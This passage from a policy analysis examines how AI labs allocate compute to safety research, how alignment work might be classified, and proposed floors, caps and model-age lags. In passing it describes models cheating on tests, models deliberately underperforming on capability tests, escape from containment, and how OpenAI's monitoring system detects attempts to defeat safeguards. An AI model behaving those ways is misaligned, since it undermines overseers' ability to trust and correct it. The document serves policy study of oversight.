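The accounts allow a rough conversion of Anthropic's 6 percent into a share of all its compute. If AI R&D took 73 percent of the company's compute, safety work took 6 percent of that, or about 4.4 percent of the total. The share would be lower if R&D took less of the total, and it can't be more than 6 percent. The estimate is crude because it applies a dollar figure from the 2026 accounts to one week of chip use in July.

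Gan's model starts from a lab that gives safety research a larger share of R&D compute than Anthropic reports. In the model, the lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and 50 percent for capability research. By the same conversion, safety research gets 5 out of 55, or about 9 percent of R&D compute, compared with Anthropic's 6 percent.

### The other labs

Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese labs don't appear to have published any kind of safety share. Soni described Anthropic's disclosures as among the most detailed public accounts of how leading companies develop AI, which suggests there is little to compare them with.

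Outsiders can estimate the denominator, total compute, for some of these companies. Epoch AI tracks the total compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI use. Where it can, it works from the electric power capacity that developers disclose, and otherwise from financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own analysis. These methods can show roughly how many chips a lab has running, but not how many are doing safety research, because a chip draws power in much the same way whatever the job.

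Spending data for Chinese labs don't list safety compute separately either. *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (Awesome Capital, 2026) describes a chart, based on Epoch AI's data, that divides the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into R&D compute, inference compute, and staff and other costs. Any compute used for safety research is included in the R&D compute figure.

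These companies have given the public no figure to hold them to, but that doesn't mean their share is zero. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes a good deal of safety research, and some of it must use compute.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Figure | Work it covers | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety work, with evenly balanced projects left out | AI R&D compute | July 13–20, 2026 |
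| Anthropic, 12% | The same | Compute for AI-led R&D | The same week |
| OpenAI, 5–10% | The increase in safety work, including monitoring | Probably all compute | Not stated, reported in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| Gan, at least 73% | Everything except paying customers | Compute spending | 2026 accounts |

Any ranking of the labs based on converting these figures is doubtful. Taken at face value, the figures put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. If OpenAI has moved at least 5 percent of all its compute to safety, it must now use at least 5 percent for safety, while Anthropic's figure converts to about 4.4 percent.

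But OpenAI's figure includes monitoring and Anthropic's may not, so either lab could be giving the larger share of its compute to safety research alone. If OpenAI's safety researchers had 1 percent of its compute before the hack and all of the extra compute went to monitoring, they would still have 1 percent, less than a quarter of Anthropic's converted share. If they had 3 percent before and got half of a 10-point increase, they would now have 8 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's share. OpenAI has published nothing that rules out either case.

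Even a properly matched ranking would compare labs by share, not by amount. A lab that gives safety research 4 percent of its compute provides more than a lab with half as much compute that gives 6 percent. The amount matters more for how much research gets done, but the share is better evidence of what a company is willing to give up for that research.

Comparing one lab's figures over time is easier than comparing labs. Soni reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly. If it keeps the same definitions and each measure covers more than a week, a fall from 6 to 4 percent would be a real sign that safety research was shrinking relative to capability research, even if no other lab published a matching figure.

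## What counts as alignment research

A company that reserves compute for alignment research needs a rule for deciding which jobs count. The rule could be based on who does the work, why they do it, or how it affects the models. Much of safety researchers' work would count under one of these criteria but not another.

### Going by the team

The simplest rule is to count every job the alignment team runs as alignment research. A company already knows who is on the team and which chips they use, so the rule takes almost no work to apply, and an auditor could check the count against staff lists.

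A team's name is a poor guide to its work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes "safety by association", the tendency to accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it, even if it would pass as an ordinary capabilities paper if someone else had written it. A company that classified research by team could also raise its alignment share overnight by moving a product group under the head of safety.

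The team rule also leaves out a lot. Most of the people who worked on aligning OpenAI's products in 2023 were outside its Superalignment team. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models. That work takes place inside large training runs, so the team rule would miss it unless the alignment team took formal charge of a run. In that case, the whole run would count.

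### Going by the purpose

Projects can instead be classified by their purpose. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a definition under which a project is safety research if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI. The paper suggests that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that the field often treats work that fits it as marginal or as not safety research at all.

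A rule that defines alignment research by its purpose can be very broad. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used an OpenAI model to identify safety papers and sort them into eight categories. Its definition of safety research included measures that make models "safer and more reliable", and its categories included bias, privacy, legal frameworks and the effect of commercial incentives on AI products. Though it may be sensible for surveying a field, this approach would let almost any work count towards a compute commitment, because a model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes is also more reliable.

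A narrower rule, limited to work aimed at alignment, would exclude most of those categories, but it would still depend on how researchers describe their own motives. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. They would have the same reason when applying for reserved chips.

The purpose rule can also exclude useful work. If engineers run an experiment to stop a coding agent from deleting files without permission, but do so to keep customers who have complained, the rule would not count their work. It would count the same experiment if an alignment researcher ran it to study alignment, as one might.

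### Going by the effects

An effects rule ignores motives and asks whether the work makes models safer, more able or both. The gain in ability that safety work produces as a side effect is its capability spillover. Suppose a lab uses *c* units of compute for capability research and *s* units for safety work, and each unit of safety work advances capabilities as much as *k* units of capability research would. Then

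effective capability compute = *c* + *k* × *s*.

The AI Futures Project modelled a lab that uses 5 percent of its compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety. It assumed the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent directly on them. That makes *k* equal to 0.2 and the lab's effective capability share 10 percent, twice the 5 percent it would report. The project chose the number for its model and did not measure it.

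An average like this doesn't help much with a single project, since *k* could be zero for one and well above 1 for another. The effects also come after the company has used the chips, so whoever classifies a job when it starts has to predict what the researchers will find and what their colleagues will do with it.

### The Safetywashing study

In 2024 Ren and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tried to measure spillover instead of arguing about it. They wanted to know whether models score higher on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of safety properties, only because they are more capable.

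The researchers began with 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They calculated the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capabilities score. Across 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative figure means the more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

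| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers hard science questions, which researchers use in experiments on overseeing AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
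| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. A company could therefore improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

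The study is good evidence about benchmarks, but it doesn't measure the spillover from a research project, because it compares finished models that differ in size, data and training. To measure one method's effect, researchers would need to test a single model's safety and ability before and after applying it. For example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, can be useful for comparing methods on one model, even though it had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across the study's chat models. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model fixed would last, because researchers have dropped similar norms before. A company could, however, make it a condition for using reserved chips.

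They also concluded that alignment theory, which works backward from possible disasters to research problems, is counterproductive as a guide to research. Their data don't support a claim that strong. The study left out interpretability, hidden backdoors and other areas without established benchmarks, and theorists worry most about failures that nobody yet knows how to test for.

Later studies make it harder to turn these correlations into a rule. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One accuracy score from BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had found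 something similar for the BBQ questions with a clear answer.

The choice of metric also affects how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16, although this correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models. Results from a couple of dozen models can therefore shift a lot when more are added.

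The finding that some safety properties get worse as models become more capable has held up better. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or that they misbehave more on their own.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities is below a set limit, citing Ren and colleagues for the measure. This seems premature, because the correlation is specific to a benchmark and the group of models tested, and a new project may have no benchmark.

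### Hard cases

The table gives likely answers for seven kinds of work a company might want to count. The first column would vary most between companies.

| Work | Does the alignment team run it? | Is it aimed at alignment? | Is it free of capability gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Sometimes | Partly | No |
| Interpretability | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Stopping a model from cheating on tests | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
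| Running misuse classifiers | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually |
| Security | Rarely | Partly | Usually |
| AI agents that do both kinds of research | Depends who starts them | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |

In preference training, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they like. This can make the model less abusive and more willing to follow instructions, and it also makes the model a much better product. Ren and colleagues set out the objection that the method has turned into "business alignment", because many of the preferences concern tasks such as summarizing and completing code. Some safety researchers blame InstructGPT, an early preference-trained model from OpenAI's alignment team, for speeding up ChatGPT's arrival and setting off a rush of investment. Others reply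 that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they probably have little effect on its pace. InstructGPT may have been an unusually large spillover, but it shows that work an alignment team does for alignment purposes can be commercially important.

A company could count only the extra compute that alignment training adds to a training run. Counting the whole run because it includes some preference training would be unreasonable. If a run would take 100 units of compute without honesty training and takes 108 with it, the company would count 8 units. It would have to estimate how much compute the run would have taken without that training, but it could test the estimate on smaller models.

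Research on models that cheat on tests is harder to classify. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training without doing the task. OpenAI lists it with deception and unauthorized access as misaligned behavior, and few alignment researchers would disagree. But a coding agent that fixes a program is worth more to customers than one that rewrites the tests. Better grading also makes later training more productive, because the model no longer gets rewards for fake solutions. So a project can clearly be alignment research and also greatly improve capabilities.

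Interpretability's spillover into capabilities is less certain. A tool that finds the internal pattern behind a lie might also find the cause of a coding error. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* treats the whole field as dual-use. That classification is too broad for a rule about individual compute jobs, because a detector that only looks for signs of deception may not make a model any more capable.

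Misuse classifiers have the opposite problem. They easily pass a test based on effects, because they add nothing to the main model's abilities, but they fail a test of whether their purpose is alignment, because they guard against misuse by users. Dean and Larsen put classifiers in a separate category, which stops a company from presenting them as research.

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do, which is useful for safety even if it doesn't change how the model behaves. Most probably have little spillover, but a test of a model's skill at AI research can be an exception. A model might deliberately do badly on such a test, and the AI Futures Project suggests catching this by training the model further on AI research tasks. If the extra training brings out skill that the model was hiding, the test has worked, but the company may also end up with a model that is better at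 AI research.

Security work includes protecting models from theft and preventing them from escaping containment. OpenAI's new rules for isolating its research environments help with containment, so they serve alignment's aim of keeping models under human oversight. But implementing them is mostly engineering, which uses staff time more than compute. OpenAI also plans to have its models continuously attack the company's defenses in simulations. This could use a lot of compute, and training models to do it well would make them better at hacking.

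AI agents make the categories even harder to separate because the same agent may work on both safety experiments and faster training methods. Dean and Larsen would divide agents' compute according to the effects of the work. That is reasonable for the compute used to run an agent, but training an agent to do research improves it at both alignment and capability work. OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build an AI that could do alignment research, and much of the compute for that project would have counted as capability work if it were classified strictly by its effects.

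A related proposal from the AI Futures Project would bar companies from using models newer than a set age, perhaps nine months, for AI research. Ideally it would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop these exemptions if they proved too complex or too easy to abuse. Alignment researchers would then have to use the older models too.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. This is an overhead on certain jobs and is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged to alignment in 2023.

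The system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute as the concern grows. The investigators check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

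OpenAI requires this for both reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. After tests on August 7 suggested that a stronger model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, the company extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra uses tools.

Monitoring adds less than 20 percent to a training run's total compute, because the overhead of about 20 percent applies only to inference. Suppose a run uses 60 units of compute for inference, to generate the model's attempts at tasks, and 40 units to adjust the model afterwards. Monitoring then adds about 12 units, or 12 percent of the run's original compute. OpenAI cautions that the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

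Monitoring must take less than a fifth of OpenAI's total compute. Even if the company only ran models and monitored all of that inference, every 100 units of inference would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units, or 16.7 percent. The real share must be lower, because OpenAI also trains models and exempts some of its inference from monitoring. Outsiders can't tell how much lower, because the company did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

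Press reports differed on this point. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gave the overhead correctly but then described it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". The Spanish technology site Xataka explained that OpenAI was not devoting 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

Monitoring AI systems isn't alignment research. OpenAI's announcement lists monitoring, alignment and security as separate safeguards. Monitoring is meant to detect bad behavior, and alignment is meant to make it less likely. Designing the detectors and measuring how often they miss something is research, but once the system works, most of its compute goes to running it.

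Counting the compute used for monitoring would also give a lab credit for safety whenever it did more capability research. Suppose a lab uses 10 units of compute for alignment research and 50 for reinforcement-learning inference, which requires another 10 for monitoring. It could report 20 units of safety compute. If it doubles the reinforcement learning, monitoring rises to 20 units and the reported total to 30, though the alignment researchers have no more compute than before. The monitoring may be well worth doing, but labs should report it separately.

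### The strict rule

Dean and Larsen's strict rule counts compute with "any positive capabilities effects" as capability work, which includes all mixed work. They admit that they can't define this crisply and that there are many edge cases. They care less about the exact line than about preventing a company from getting large capability gains from compute it reports as something else.

They describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" capability spillovers and safety-related inference as having no "significant" ones. A small spillover would fail a rule against "any" spillover but could pass under either of the other two words. A regulator would have to choose one of the three.

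The main objection is that the rule excludes much of the most useful alignment research. The AI Futures Project, which published Dean and Larsen's proposal in November, wrote in August that most research will probably mix safety and capabilities. If so, a strict rule would count only a small category of pure safety work and would exclude research on reward hacking and preference training, as well as some interpretability research.

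The consequences are worst under a cap, a maximum share for capability research. For example, two projects might each need 10 units of compute. One would make models considerably more capable and do nothing for safety, while the other would make them slightly more capable and much more honest. Both count equally against the cap, so a company that cares mostly about capabilities will drop the honesty project. A rule meant to slow capabilities would then make the remaining research less safe.

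A defender of the strict rule can answer that mixed work needs less protection, because companies already have a commercial reason to stop their coding agents from cheating. Reserved chips are most valuable for research that no product team would fund. This is a good argument for a strict definition when the promise is a floor (a minimum share for safety work), since the company can still do as much mixed work as it likes with the rest of its compute. The argument is much weaker for a cap, because mixed projects then have to compete with pure capability research for a limited supply of compute.

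The AI Futures Project's August proposal tries to avoid the classification problem through publication. Companies could use the reserved compute for whatever they called safety research, but by default they would have to publish the results and code. A company that used it for capability research would pay for all the chips and share the benefits with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best models and production code to keep them secret, which would make the safety research less relevant. The proposal would therefore allow some pre-approved exceptions and let researchers ask outside auditors for more, as long as any capability progress was still published.

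Its other suggestion is to keep the research private and have auditors review it. They would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models. The required share would depend on the size of that gain. Mixed research could then count even though it affects capabilities. The auditors would need to understand the company's unpublished methods well and would often have to judge a result's value before anyone had tried to use it.

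## The shares and rules that have been proposed

Most proposals either set a minimum for safety work or cap capability research. Some newer rules instead control when a lab can use a new model for capability research, and a few programs support alignment researchers outside the labs.

### Floors

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on major tech companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The figure reflects their view that this funding should be comparable to funding for capabilities, and isn't an estimate of what the research would cost.

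The call is also for a share of money, not compute. Suppose a lab has an R&D budget of $3 billion, including $2.1 billion for compute. It could meet the call by spending $400 million on safety researchers' salaries, $200 million on grants and outside audits, $100 million on privacy and fairness, and $300 million on compute for safety work. Safety work, counting ethical use, would get a third of the budget but only 14 percent of the R&D compute.

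The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal would put two floors into US law. Frontier companies would have to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The project says either floor could slow AI development by itself if it were high enough, but recommends both to balance feasibility and safety. Companies would keep earning revenue from customers, and the safety floor would stop them from putting all their remaining compute into stronger models.

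A minimum share of compute for serving customers has a loophole, because serving customers can produce training data. A friendly outside firm could pay to run a lab's model on thousands of programming tasks, then sell the graded attempts back to the lab. So the project would also have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

The safety floor would begin at about 5 percent, a figure chosen to be low enough that it would be acceptable even if companies in effect spent all of that compute on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the compute seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the floor to perhaps 25 percent.

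The starting floor would barely change the number of chips Anthropic devotes to safety work, which may already take close to 5 percent of its compute. Publishing the code and results would be a bigger change. The 70 percent floor for customers would be much harder to meet, since customers recently accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending.

The project also describes an emergency version in which the customer floor is 100 percent. A company would have to leave idle any chips it couldn't use for customers, so all frontier training would stop. Human researchers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies could generate training data beforehand to use once the pause ended.

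The project itself objects that fixed percentages cause most of their delay while AI is still relatively weak. It would prefer to gain the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are better at helping with alignment. One response is a minimum share that rises with AI capability.

### A quarter of compute at 205 points

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies commit to a rising minimum share of compute for safety work, or that governments press them to do so. The share would reach 25 percent by the time models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and would keep rising as models improved further. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scores 169.

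The 25 percent comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and 25 is the midpoint. The 205 comes from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at about $3 billion to $6 billion. Taking $4.5 billion for the hack, Chernobyl was about 156 times as costly, which is a little over seven doublings. If danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, then

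169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 205.

The estimated cost of the hack has little effect on the result. The formula gives 208 at $3 billion and 203 at $6 billion. The figure of 5 points per doubling matters more, and it is a weak part of the calculation. It comes from a past relationship between the index and the length of tasks that AI models can complete. ptd uses task length as a stand-in for danger but admits that this is inaccurate. At 6 points per doubling, the result would be 213.

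That difference matters because the AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything at about 210 points. On that forecast, a floor triggered at 213 would start after such AI had arrived, and one triggered at 205 would start only one of ptd's doublings before it. ptd concedes that the proposal looks like "a bad joke" next to the demands of the main pacing plans, but defends it on the grounds that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stronger rules.

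The nuclear analogy supports having a substantial safety budget, but not this specific number. Engineers add containment and backup cooling until a reactor meets a safety standard, and the cost of doing so determines the safety share. Alignment has no comparable standard, so spending the same percentage wouldn't ensure the same level of safety. Most nuclear safety spending also goes to equipment that engineers know how to build. The nearest equivalent in an AI lab is probably monitoring and security, whereas alignment researchers are still looking for methods that work.

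The timing fits the analogy even less well. A nuclear plant needs its containment building before anyone loads the fuel, but ptd's rule would take effect only once an AI disaster could be as costly as Chernobyl. Research that gets its compute then may take years to produce anything useful.

### Caps

Dean and Larsen would cap capability research directly. Their November 2026 proposal illustrates the change with their invented lab.

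| Use | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% | −45 |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% | −1 |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% | +32 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 0 |

The total share for capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent. Customers get 32 of the 46 percentage points this frees, and non-capabilities research gets 7. The other uses all grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the 11 percent for non-capabilities research looks like the result of scaling everything up in proportion rather than a separate judgment about how much safety research the lab needs.

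Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use that term for the period when AI progress accelerates sharply because AI systems speed up the research. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

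A simple calculation suggests that a delay of about a year is at least plausible. Going from 66 to 15 percent divides a lab's capability compute by 4.4. If its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan estimates Anthropic's compute spending recently did, the capped lab regains its old amount of capability compute after about 13 months and stays about 13 months behind where it would have been. This calculation considers only the quantity of compute and ignores other factors, such as better algorithms and the work of AI researchers, so it can't replace a proper forecast. It does show that a percentage cap delays growth in capability compute without ending it.

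A limit on the amount of compute would not loosen in this way. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for R&D, a progressive tax on R&D compute below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs to make evasion harder. The hard limits are for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI or catastrophic misuse, while the tax is for harms that grow gradually, where society mainly needs time to adapt. Safety research is also R&D, so unless the rules exempt it, a company at its limit could run another alignment experiment only by giving up other research.

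### Why a floor is not a cap

The two kinds of rule have different effects, especially when a lab is growing. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for capability research, 5 for safety work and 35 for customers. A year later it has 400 units.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety work | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with 100 units | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| A year later, no rule | 240 | 20 | 140 |
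| 25% safety floor, with the extra taken from capability research | 160 | 100 | 140 |
| 15% capability cap, with everything freed going to customers | 60 | 20 | 320 |
| 70% customer floor and 25% safety floor | 20 | 100 | 280 |

With the safety floor, the lab gives safety work 20 times as much compute as it did a year earlier. Capability research still gets 2.7 times as much, even though the entire increase in the safety share comes out of its share. If the lab took that compute from customers instead, capability research would lose nothing. A safety floor is therefore a poor way to slow AI down unless it is very high.

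Under the cap, capability research gets no more compute than it had a year earlier, but safety work gets only the 20 units it would have received anyway. The lab has a strong commercial reason to choose this allocation, because customers pay for compute, while safety research mostly brings in no revenue. The cap would give alignment researchers some time, but perhaps no other benefit.

The last row combines a floor for safety work with a tight limit on capability research. It is the only one that both expands safety work and shrinks capability research. Even with the capability spillover that the AI Futures Project assumes, effective capability compute would be 40 units, a third less than the lab has today.

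### When the rules would start

| Proposal | Who must act | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors | Major tech companies and public funders | No condition |
| AI Futures Project | US frontier companies | Pilots now, the full floors when AI can automate coding |
| ptd | AI companies, perhaps under government pressure | 205 points on Epoch AI's index |
| Dean and Larsen | AI companies, at first voluntarily | January 2027 in their estimate |

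The AI Futures Project would impose its full floors at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its team members' median forecasts for that point fall between 2027 and 2030. Some of them think starting aggressive pacing today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They all support starting with a moderate version, such as a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent, so that companies and officials can learn how to run one.

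One danger of waiting is that people may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the trigger when AI is already well past it. Another is that the government could change its mind in the meantime. The project's main worry about starting too early is that the US has only a limited lead over China. It estimates that Chinese companies would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped altogether. If so, a cap that covered only American labs and delayed them by a year could use up much of that lead, though Chinese labs would also have fewer American advances to copy.

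Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are more cautious. If pacing becomes necessary, they would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once AI crossed that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, so for now they mostly recommend preparation. They also want to avoid rules that put more cautious labs at a disadvantage. A voluntary cap could easily do that to the first company that adopts it.

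### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary, time-based restriction on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it can still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei called the rule an experiment.

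Amodei wants a law requiring frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Labs already use AI for ordinary tasks such as filtering data, and the waiting period is a way to draw a line between such tasks and full recursive self-improvement.

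For two weeks, the rule allows only safety researchers to use the newest model for research, but it doesn't reserve any chips for them. Capability researchers can keep using the previous model with as much compute as the company gives them. The rule therefore gives safety teams a real advantage only if the new model is much better at research than the previous one.

The rule's effect also depends on how often new models arrive. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 48 days apart. If a lab finished training a new frontier model every 48 days, a 14-day rule would keep the newest one out of capability research about 29 percent of the time. Under a 60-day rule, capability researchers would always work with an older model than safety researchers, because each model's replacement would arrive before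 the wait ended.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay from both versions. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
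| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait is based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. A company that could exempt small improvements would lose less time.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considered a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that once self-improvement took off, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six such waits would add at most 84 days, and probably fewer, because older models would keep doing research during each wait. Lifland called the rule's effect "non-negligible" and saw value in the practice, but he also wanted a much longer wait.

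Another problem with the exemption for safety work is that, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capability. A project to stop a coding agent from cheating on its tests could plausibly count as either, and during those 14 days the label would determine whether researchers could use the company's best model.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month minimum age for models used in AI research is a much stricter version of the same idea. The project expected this rule to allow faster progress than its compute floors would while AI was weaker, and slower progress once AI was more capable, which is closer to the pattern it wants. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judged caps to be about as good as lags like this one, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they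 would combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

### The six-week training delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. No particular incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

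The delay applies to one training run, so it is neither a floor nor a cap. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following. These figures measure staffing rather than compute. Smaller-scale capability research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

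That continuing research helps explain why Lifland expects the delay to have so little effect. In his model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Six weeks can still be a real commercial sacrifice for Anthropic, but a company that continues its research during the delay can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

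Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month. It also argues that outsiders can't confirm the original start date or see when training begins. The October disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but it also makes the November announcement less of a new concession than the headlines suggested.

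### Compute for outside researchers

A company can also support alignment research by giving resources to people it doesn't employ. The Alignment Project, a UK fund for alignment research, has more than £27 million from backers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The fund is measured in pounds and doesn't set aside a stated share of any backer's compute.

Even a large fund buys little compute compared with a frontier lab. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour and $1.30 to the pound, £27 million would rent about 2,000 H100s for a year if the fund spent everything on chips. That is a little over 0.1 percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Many of the fund's projects are theoretical and need few chips, so this comparison is a better measure of how much compute grants can supply than of the fund's value.

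The AI Futures Project would let companies meet some or all of their safety floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, an idea it credits to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. If OpenAI donated one percentage point of a 25 percent floor, the nonprofits would get more than eight times as much compute in a year as the whole fund could rent. They could also choose projects that the company's leaders would reject, which would have helped researchers in the position of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

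Donated chips don't come with the company's models. An outside group could train small models with deliberate flaws or study models whose weights anyone can download, but it couldn't examine the internal activity of an unreleased model without the developer's permission. To support research on the most capable systems, a donation would have to include access to the models as well as chips.

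## Whether more compute produces more alignment research

Reserving compute for alignment research helps only if the researchers are short of it and would use more of it well. OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted more chips than it got. But Hindustan Times reports that capability researchers complain of the same shortage, so refused requests don't show which team would have learned more from extra chips.

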